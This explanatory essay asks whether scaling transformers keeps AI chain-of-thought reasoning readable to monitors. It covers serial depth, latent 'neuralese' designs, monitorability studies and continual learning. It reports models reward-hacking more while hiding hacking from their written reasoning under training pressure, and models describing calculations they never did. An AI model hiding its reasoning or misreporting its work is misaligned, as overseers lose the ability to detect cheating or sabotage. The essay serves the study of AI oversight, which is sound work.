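# Can scaling transformers keep AI reasoning readable, or will new architectures hide it?

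## How a language model reasons in writing and out of sight

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models on very large collections of human writing. Since 2024, they have also trained the models to write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought, before answering a hard question. The steps are fed back into the model as input, so part of its reasoning happens in text that people can read. This is useful for safety because an overseer, usually another program, can scan the steps for signs that a model is cheating on a test or planning sabotage.

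How long AI reasoning stays readable depends on where further progress comes from. Nearly all leading models share one design, the transformer, and the way information moves through a transformer pushes long reasoning into text. Models will still tend to do their long reasoning in text if larger transformers with more training gain the abilities that today's models lack. But if developers turn to other designs, models may do that reasoning in lists of numbers that nobody can read.

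### One sum, answered two ways

When a model is given the sum 36 + 59, software first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, symbols) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen, and each layer computes new vectors from the ones it receives.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within one position. In the sum, attention layers move the relevant information about "36" and "59" to the position where the answer is due, and MLP layers process it there. A single run through the layers from bottom to top is called a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model uses the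 last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token and adds it to the text before the next pass begins.

If the model has to answer 36 + 59 at once, and "95" is one token, it has to do the whole sum in one forward pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a small production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this. The calculation runs along parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. None of this appears in the text. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what Anthropic's researchers found inside. They guess that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in a single pass without such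 a guide.

If the model writes out its steps before answering, it might produce "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 95". It generates each token with a separate forward pass that takes all the earlier tokens as input. When the model reaches the tens column, the carried 1 is already in the text, so no layer has to work it out again.

A model doesn't need to write out its steps to add two two-digit numbers. A longer problem might be to add 59 to 36, multiply by 7, subtract 128, and divide by 3. Each operation needs the result of the one before it (95, then 665, then 537, then 179), so a model that follows the steps as given has to do them in sequence. If the chain is long enough and has no mathematical shortcut, the model has too few layers to finish it in one pass. A model that writes down each result only has to do one operation at a time.

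### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The general form of this argument comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers at the large AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It helps to picture a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell of the grid holds a vector. To compute the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, the model uses the vectors one layer down, at position *t* and at the positions before it:

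h(l, t) = f( h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t) )

Every step therefore moves information up a layer, and may also move it right, to a later token. So in a model with *L* layers, a chain of dependent steps inside the grid can have at most *L* steps, however long the text is.

Suppose a useful intermediate result first appears in layer 50 of 60. Later positions can read it from layer 51 onwards, which leaves ten layers to use it. To start a long new calculation, the result has to return to the first layer, and only the token the model has just written goes from the last layer back to the first. In a model with *L* layers, writing *n* tokens therefore extends the longest possible chain of sequential steps from *L* to roughly *n* × *L*, and the chain passes through text each time it returns to the first layer. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while the vectors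 passed between layers contain thousands of numbers.

A transformer can do a great deal of computation without writing it down. Attention lets later positions use vectors from earlier ones, so information the model never wrote can persist from token to token. A transformer also computes a vast amount in parallel, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). But without writing, it cannot run a long *serial* computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The paper turns this limit into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest serial computation a model can do between one readable point and the next.

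Even if a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to read it, because the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues answer that training on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. They combine this tendency with the need to write in the "externalized reasoning property": for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The need to write follows from the architecture and lasts as long as the architecture does, but a developer could train away the legibility without changing the architecture. Much of the recent training of these models is reinforcement learning in which the developer rewards correct final answers, which gives the model no incentive to keep its steps in plain English. In *Chain of Thought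 Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak says that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though nobody is sure how much this hinders oversight.

A model's written reasoning can also omit or misreport what it did internally. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a square root that it could work out, the written steps matched the internal ones. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it. When they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Korbak thinks researchers make too much of such cases because they tend to test models on tasks where the chain of thought isn't needed and can be mere performance. That seems right for easy tasks, but less so for the cosine, which was too hard for the model, so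 it described a calculation it never did. From the wiring argument, an overseer can conclude only that if a model completes a long serial task, some of the reasoning it used went through the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that the text may still omit the incriminating part, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

### Reasoning that leaves no written steps

Hidden reasoning, meaning any reasoning that does not pass through readable text, takes several forms, and people in this debate often run them together.

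Two of them already occur in ordinary transformers, where they are called out-of-context reasoning. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines this as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not in the context window, the text available to the model. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that reasons in context writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela was the 1989 laureate, so the answer is Cela. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined the two facts inside its forward pass.

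The model might just have memorised the answer. Evans, who works at the research group Truthful AI, says that researchers often can't tell, so they look for questions that are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Lindsey and colleagues went further with a similar question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a pattern of activity that represented Texas, between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they suppressed this pattern and switched on the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it was only reciting a memorised answer. However, a direct shortcut operated alongside the two-step route, and the method gives its inventors a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment therefore shows that unwritten two-step reasoning happens, but gives little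 idea of how often.

More recently, Anthropic has described a set of internal patterns in Claude, which it calls the J-space, that seem to serve as a small unwritten workspace. When the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can produce the country's capital, currency or continent. When Anthropic blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost the abilities Anthropic describes as higher-order.

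In the other form of out-of-context reasoning, a model trained on many separate facts can afterwards state the pattern that connects them, with no examples in its prompt and no written steps. Suppose the training data consist of thousands of financial decisions in which the model always takes the riskier option, but the word "risk" never appears. If the model later describes itself as fond of risk, it has reached a conclusion that no document contained. Evans writes that some aspect of this reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store the data.

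The number of layers limits how many facts a model can chain together in one forward pass, but it has much less effect on what the model can absorb in training, which consists of a very large number of small adjustments to the model's weights. This matters for readability because a conclusion can form over the whole training run, and a single pass then only has to retrieve it.

Latent reasoning differs from both because an ordinary transformer cannot do it. The developer has to change the design so that the model's internal vectors go back in at the bottom of the stack. The standard example is COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta in 2024. It feeds the final layer's vector straight in as the next input instead of picking a token, which adds the missing path down the grid. A model of this kind can run any number of forward passes in a row with nothing readable in between. Journalists and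 some researchers call this "neuralese", often loosely. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses the word for any reasoning that a model does "in its head" in a form humans cannot reliably understand.

### What scaling covers, and where a new architecture begins

Scaling means doing more of what already works. Developers increase the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the layers), the amount of training data, the amount of reinforcement learning, and the length of the chain of thought a model writes before it answers.

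These affect readability differently. Extra parameters can make layers wider or add more layers, but only adding layers lengthens the hidden chain much. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety research group Redwood Research, reports that openly published models have gained little depth in recent years, and that developers have lengthened reasoning by having models write more. This kind of scaling adds to the reasoning people can read. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the architecture, but it may change how the model writes.

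In this report, an architecture is "new" if it lets a model compute at length without passing through tokens whose meaning comes from human writing. Engineers often change transformers in ways that don't meet this definition. Many models now use a mixture of experts, for example, in which each token goes through only some of the weights. This opens no path back to the lower layers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that it probably makes the hidden chain shorter.

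Sheffield and colleagues have turned this idea into a test to apply before training starts. An intermediate output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-made material such as prose or code, the developer has not since added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a stand-in for some other kind of data. COCONUT fails because its intermediate outputs are vectors. A scheme that gives the model an extra vocabulary of abstract tokens with no human meaning also fails. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes, even where it leaves the chain of thought garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose to allow this because nobody can know before training how garbled the text will get. A model can therefore pass the test and still be hard to read.

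Looped transformers fall between ordinary scaling and latent reasoning. They run some of their layers several times on the same token before writing anything, so text is no longer strictly the only route from a late layer back to an early one. Yet 60 layers run twice give about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers run once, and nobody would call a 120-layer transformer a new kind of architecture. Two loops therefore look like another form of scaling, but two hundred would look much more like latent reasoning, and the number of loops is easier to raise than the number of layers. Hashim recounts that in September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model, and that the company's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

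### Three questions in one

Whether scaling will keep AI reasoning readable is really three questions, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different ones.

A capability bottleneck is an ability that current models lack and need for further progress. A common candidate is continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience after a model is in use. If bigger transformers trained for longer pick up such abilities, further progress won't require a new architecture.

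If scaling leaves a bottleneck in place, a new architecture that removes it need not be unreadable, though the two are often linked in discussion. For example, a model that learns on the job might keep its memories as written notes or as stored vectors. On Sheffield and colleagues' measure, the notes add nothing to the hidden chain of reasoning, while stored vectors can lengthen it each time the model builds on an earlier one.

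Developers might adopt opaque designs even if they didn't need to. English is an inefficient medium for a computer, as Hashim notes, and looping gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that technical and commercial pressures could make AI reasoning unreadable.

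A little arithmetic shows how the answers combine. Let *b* be the probability that scaling leaves a bottleneck, *o* the probability that removing it then takes an opaque design, and *a* the probability that developers go opaque when they don't have to. If developers always adopt what they need, the probability of hidden reasoning is

b·o + (1 − b·o)·a

If *b* and *o* are each 50% and *a* is 40%, figures invented for illustration, the result is 55%. If someone proved that scaling is enough, *b* would fall to zero, but the result would fall only to 40%, because it would then depend entirely on what developers choose when an opaque design is merely cheaper.

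## The case that scaling is enough and leaves the odds of hidden reasoning unchanged

Suppose larger transformers, trained for longer, do pick up every ability that today's models lack. Then no missing ability pushes developers towards a design that reasons in vectors, and it is tempting to conclude that readable reasoning is no worse off than before. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A transformer that writes down its steps can in principle carry out any long computation.
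2. Scaling has kept removing limits that people took to be built into language models.
3. So no missing ability will force developers to adopt a new design.
4. So hidden reasoning stays about as likely as it was.

No single author seems to hold all of these views. The claim about written steps is a result in theoretical computer science. The claim about scaling goes back to Gwern's essay *scaling hypothesis*, which treats intelligence as simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), defends a version of it in *An Alien Mind*. The podcaster Patel (2023) comes closest to putting a probability on step 3, at 70%, in *Will scaling work?*. People tend to assume the last step rather than defend it, and Pachocki rejects much of it.

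### What written steps add

A ball is under one of five upturned cups, and a model has to say where it ends up after a long list of swaps, such as the second cup with the fifth, then the first with the third. The task is easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each note depends only on the previous note and the latest swap, so a longer list takes more notes but no more layers.

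Without notes, the model has to get from the list to the answer in a fixed number of layers. If its numbers have limited precision, a transformer working this way can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits that grow wider but not deeper as the input gets longer, and whose gates each do only simple logic or a majority vote. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking the cups through lists of any length is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer will fail at some list length in a single pass, however much it has been trained.

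Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing out steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to *n*, the model can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, including the cups. (This result assumes a slightly generalised form of the normalisation that transformers apply between layers.) If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation.

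*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that a transformer of constant depth can evaluate any logic circuit with *T* gates in about *T* written steps. It writes the value of one gate at a time and looks back at the values it needs for the next.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, makes this point when it uses Merrill and Sabharwal's result to argue against the claim that language models can never reason generally. The result means only that nobody can rule out general reasoning from the architecture alone.

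The theorems are also a poor guide to how much a particular model has to write, because they concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. A model could work through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A model with sixty layers might have room for those rounds, if training found this method. Other problems, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by some large number, have no known shortcut like this.

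The proofs also don't require the chain of thought to be in English. The written steps in Li and colleagues' proof are only gate values, ones and zeros. The theory supports the claim that a transformer can do without a channel for vectors, but it applies equally to a chain of thought that no person could follow.

### The record of limits that fell

The evidence for scaling has always come more from its track record than from theory. According to *LLM Generality*, some people argued as late as 2020 that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

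Patel's December 2023 essay presents both sides as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic says that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than exists, and that nobody has used reinforcement learning to add abilities to a model, only to bring out ones already there. The Believer replies that reinforcement learning gets much easier once a model is right one time in a hundred, because the developer can reward that success and the rate will climb. Patel put the odds at 70% that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) by 2040.

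The Believer's guess about reinforcement learning has held up well. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, credits training on tasks with automatically checked answers for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It is less clear whether this training adds abilities or only draws out existing ones, since most of what models know still comes from human-made data.

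*LLM Generality* describes a limit on language models that was overcome almost as its author was writing about it. The task was to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. Bigger models did better, but even the biggest scored close to zero when researchers disguised the problem by replacing its words with odd or random ones. This suggested that the models were matching examples they had seen, not planning. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which did much better on both the plain and the disguised versions. A note added to the essay calls this a strong reason to think that language models can reason generally after all. This was about the best way to overcome the limit while keeping reasoning readable, because o1-preview's advantage was that it wrote out a long chain of thought.

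The same happened with the ARC puzzles, visual problems that smart people find fairly easy. In 2024, *LLM Generality* gave language models on their own only a 10% chance of reaching the contest's 85% mark before hybrid systems did. Reasoning models have since passed 85% on the first version of the test. The organisers have released harder versions, the third of which consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out.

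These results are good evidence that progress continues, but weak evidence that the plain transformer is still producing it. For example, part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looped layers, and Pachocki has promised to share more about the architecture later (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). When a company keeps a design secret, outsiders can't tell how much of a higher score came from computing power, data, reinforcement learning, or altered layers. To find out, someone would have to train a plain transformer and an altered one on the same data with the same computing power. A leading developer that did this would have commercial reasons to keep the result to itself.

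The word "scaling" is also ambiguous. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", and he counts OpenAI's early work on scaling up recurrent networks as a precursor of its GPT models. Recurrent networks are an older design that carries vectors forward from one word to the next. So on his view scaling worked before OpenAI's language models were transformers, and it could keep working after they stop being transformers. Patel's 70% also includes algorithmic progress. Someone can accept both men's views on scaling and still expect a change of architecture, so step 3 follows from step 2 only if "scaling" means scaling the current transformer.

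It also matters which kind of scaling has done the work. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. The measure is the average surprise per token,

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where *N* is the number of tokens in a test text that the model has not seen. Researchers also call it log-perplexity, and lower is better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On his reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and he calls the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. The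 numbers need some caution, because the models split text into tokens differently and OpenAI admits that its test text was small. But if they are roughly right, most of the record that people cite for scaling comes from a period when models improved by writing more. That period may not be a good guide to what happens when the underlying model improves too.

### Three meanings of "unchanged"

The argument concludes that hidden reasoning stays about as likely as before. This could mean that developers are about as likely to change the design, that models can do about as much reasoning without writing it down, or that what they write stays about as readable. Showing that scaling is enough does not establish all three.

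The argument is strongest on the chance of a new design. If no ability is missing, the earlier formula reduces to *a*, the chance that developers adopt an opaque design without needing to. The chance of a new design then falls rather than staying unchanged, unless one already gave the bottleneck almost no weight. Many well-placed people give the bottleneck a lot of weight. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

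Even if scaling, Hassabis's other half, proved to be enough, the search for new designs would continue. OpenAI, which has benefited from scaling as much as anyone, recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. The scaling argument therefore gives no reason to think *a* is small.

If OpenAI's findings are right, the argument is wrong about the amount of unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from November, examines "no-CoT capability", or how well a model does when it answers without written steps. Base models with lower perplexity do better at this. So better pretraining improves both a model's text prediction and its ability to solve problems without writing out the steps.

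This is compatible with the limit on layers. A model with the same number of layers may use them better, do more in parallel, or recall a result that a weaker model would have to derive. Researchers would have to measure how much hidden reasoning this adds, and of what kind. But the progress that the scaling argument predicts directly lets models do more without writing, so anyone making that argument can't assume this ability stays fixed.

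### Whether ordinary training keeps the writing readable

Korbak lists four threats to readable reasoning, and only one of them, a shift to latent reasoning, needs a new architecture. The other three are a drift away from legible English, direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and indirect pressure on it, all of which can happen in an ordinary transformer.

Pachocki said something similar in early September 2026, when safety researchers were attacking OpenAI over Astra. He wrote that monitoring might well get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He had an obvious motive to say so, since his critics objected to the architecture. His defence is not very reassuring, because it implies that readability can decline even if nobody changes the design. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki also co-wrote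 the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. He promised to write more on the subject.

He did so within days. In *An Alien Mind* he writes that OpenAI's evaluations show its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "progressively diminishing", and he gives several causes. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and with calls to software tools. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. But it has to supervise much of this other text, and the boundary between the two is becoming less clear. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning process, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even without written reasoning.

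None of these is a new architecture. But the November study, on which Pachocki was a senior author, lists both lower perplexity, which comes with ordinary progress, and "some architectural changes" as things that improve reasoning without written steps. His September remark therefore seems too broad, though it may still be true of Astra. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident the model's architecture had not caused its drop in monitorability.

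The study also measures how much a model can control what appears in its chain of thought, and OpenAI finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Monitoring works best when a model can't avoid revealing its plans, so greater control weakens one reason to rely on monitoring. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can control its chain of thought may never use that ability to deceive anyone. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

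Outsiders may be slow to notice such control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

Cheng also cites an experiment from the safety card for a later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google examined a small training run, separate from any product, in which the training process put pressure on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Over the run, signs of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the chain of thought. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the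 chain of thought, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

That comparison is useful because it suggests that pressure on the thoughts caused the result, without any change of design. But it is still one small run, reported by its developer. The result also comes from a practice that Korbak, Pachocki and many others advise against, rather than from ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

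The evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning is more encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found that training did not materially reduce monitorability overall. But on some tasks that the model could do with less reasoning, the chain of thought got shorter and monitorability fell. They warn that monitorability may be fragile under new training methods, new data or further scaling. Their results don't necessarily conflict with Pachocki's later account, because the runs came before the recent improvement in pretraining, and an average can hide losses on tasks that a stronger model finds easy.

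### Why the text might stay in English anyway

Defenders of the scaling argument have a good reply to at least part of this. They say natural language may be a stable optimum for models trained on human text. If so, any small shift away from reasoning in ordinary words would make a model worse, so training has no easy path to a different medium.

The main reason to expect models to keep reasoning in words is their training data. The internet is full of proofs, explanations and arguments in which people spell out their steps, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to reason in the same form. Models have no comparable library of vector-based reasoning to imitate. They also have to produce essays, emails and code for people, so a model that thought in another medium would have to translate. Finally, words may be a good medium for long chains of reasoning. A small error in a vector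 can grow as the model passes it along, but each time the model picks a token, it returns to one of a fixed set of symbols, which gives small errors less chance to accumulate.

I think this is a strong reason to expect that developers won't drift into vector-based reasoning by accident, and a fair reason to expect most written reasoning to remain recognisable as English. The argument weakens as reinforcement learning on final answers makes up more of a model's training, because it doesn't reward plain writing. A model could then drop words, shift their meanings or develop a shorthand while staying close to English, since each change would be too small to meet much resistance.

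An optimum that keeps the vocabulary stable also doesn't solve the problem in Google's experiment. By the end of that run, the model used the same language but mentioned hacking less in its chain of thought, even though it was hacking more. A model can keep its vocabulary and still omit what a monitor most needs to see.

Developers may be able to train some of the lost information back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

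I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where *C* is the chain of thought, *Y* is the output and H is uncertainty. The reward is high when reading the steps removes a lot of doubt about what the model will do. They tried it on three models whose written reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compressing the chain of thought, one through training against a monitor, and one through further training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with no such damage, the new training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

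In principle, a private code could earn this reward as well as plain English, because the reasoning steps only have to predict the output. But the reasoning was also more useful to separate monitors, which suggests that the models kept using words in roughly their usual sense, as we would expect if the natural-language argument is right.

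## The case that some abilities need new architectures

The scaling argument fails at its third step if larger transformers still lack an ability that AI needs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks they do. Before leaving the company in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that an age of research has replaced the age of scaling. The publication Transformer reports that LeCun's startup AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion, as has Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, used to lead reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind.

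In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three-quarters of the researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning. "Current approaches" also covers training methods, so a researcher could give this answer and still expect transformers to remain in use.

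Sceptics differ on what is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum essay, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, at least for planning, given o1-preview's results on the disguised block puzzles. The more careful versions of the case concern four abilities, which depend on architecture to quite different degrees.

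### Learning on the job

A new employee may take six months to become useful, while they learn whom to ask, which mistakes keep happening, and how the parts of the company fit together. A language model can't learn a job this way because its developer freezes the weights before release. The model can use whatever is in its context window, but after the session it keeps only the notes that software has saved for it.

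Further training, the obvious remedy, can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier, because the network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. If they do, scaling alone won't fix the problem.

The best-known advocate of this view is Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He first objects that holding six months of experience in a long enough context window, as the scaling answer proposes, would take too much storage. He estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes per token for the vectors that attention uses, so a million tokens of experience would take up 320 gigabytes. During training, the same model stores only about 0.075 bits per token in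 its weights, roughly 35 million times less.

Patel also doubts that learners need perfect recall. People forget most of what they observe and keep a few intuitions, and he thinks this compression helps them generalize. He doesn't think notes can replace that process. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try the instrument once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another beginner.

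The saxophone example is well chosen because playing is hard to put into words, but much office knowledge is easier to write down. A commenter under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model could in principle fill its database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, and that there is no good reason to deny that such a system has learned. Models are also getting better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes leaving an irrelevant note about an apple in a model's memory. Claude ignores the note, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brings it up. The essay predicts that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any breakthrough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

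*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compares weight updates with written notes. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, tasks in stages and tested eight methods of updating it between stages. Two of the methods only rewrote text. GEPA revises the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook.

In one test, the model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the biology stage began. Only SDFT, a method that updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, finished with all three scores at or above their starting points.

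SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers had the model learn from monthly changes in Wikipedia and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most new facts because it could write them straight into the instructions, but its score on the unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26.

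The test closest to real work used chains of actions in Gmail, where the model might create a label, rename it, and apply the renamed label to an email. A written playbook helped a larger model, Qwen-32B, at every chain length, raising its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

The researchers conclude that rewriting prompts is not enough in most of the situations they tested, but no method was best in all of them. The main comparisons also used one small model with its written reasoning switched off. A stronger model that could reason about its notes might benefit much more from them.

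SDFT and the reinforcement learning methods that the researchers tested all train ordinary transformers. Evidence that lasting learning has to go into the weights therefore doesn't yet show that it needs a new architecture. Patel himself doubts that architecture is the main bottleneck and suspects that the harder problem is choosing the objective for the updates.

One answer he likes is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, this method uses two copies of the model, one with the whole session in its context and one without. The second copy attempts the task, and training nudges its predictions towards those the first copy would make. The second copy only has to learn how the session changed the model's behaviour, so it doesn't need to memorise the transcript.

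Teaching a model new facts continually in its weights may be difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on models from the Qwen3 family that learned just twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a fact they had learned but had more trouble using it. Training on varied examples of the fact helped more than repeating it.

### Learning from a few examples

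Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 hours of supervised driving. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, yet the publication Transformer notes that the system still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason.

Sutskever considers this gap fundamental. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why people learn to drive so quickly, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little practice, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. Sutskever infers that humans have a better way of learning. He expects a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

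Part of Sutskever's explanation is that a teenage driver senses immediately when they are driving badly, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A value function is an estimate of how well things are going. Sutskever thinks better value functions would make training more efficient, but says that anything they can do is possible without them, only more slowly. He has views about the deeper principle but declined to share them, so the interview leaves unclear whether his remedy is a new architecture, let alone whether people could read its reasoning.

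Progress so far doesn't seem to have closed the gap. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example. In a later essay on continual learning, he explains why this could hold them back. Reinforcement learning works well when a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a task. This is easy for a coding problem, but harder for a purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block the bots. There may be no way to do it for winning a court case or building a company.

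The usual reply is that inefficient training matters little, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. How fast the finished model learns within a session matters more, and this has been improving. Patel accepts the improvement but thinks it is an open question how far it will carry over to jobs that nobody can simulate.

Extra computation can also replace some of the missing data. Patel cites EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step it takes in the real game, it takes dozens in simulation. Patel speculates that a language model could do something similar by building its own practice environments and training on them. He calls this dreaming and would count it as another kind of scaling, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But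 a courtroom is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, has long defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle gives only a few examples of an unfamiliar rule. To solve them, he favours a neural network that guides a search through short computer programs until one fits the examples. Reasoning models without this design have since passed the ARC contest's target score on the first version of the puzzles.

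### A model of the physical world

Predicting what will happen to a glass near the edge of a table helps you decide whether to move it. LeCun thinks that AI needs a world model, a learned simulation of how actions lead to consequences, and that predicting the next word is a poor way to get one.

His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to use computation on details such as the pattern of the tablecloth. JEPA compresses the scene into a vector that leaves out such details, and predicts the vector for what comes next. An agent could then compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. In one demonstration, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

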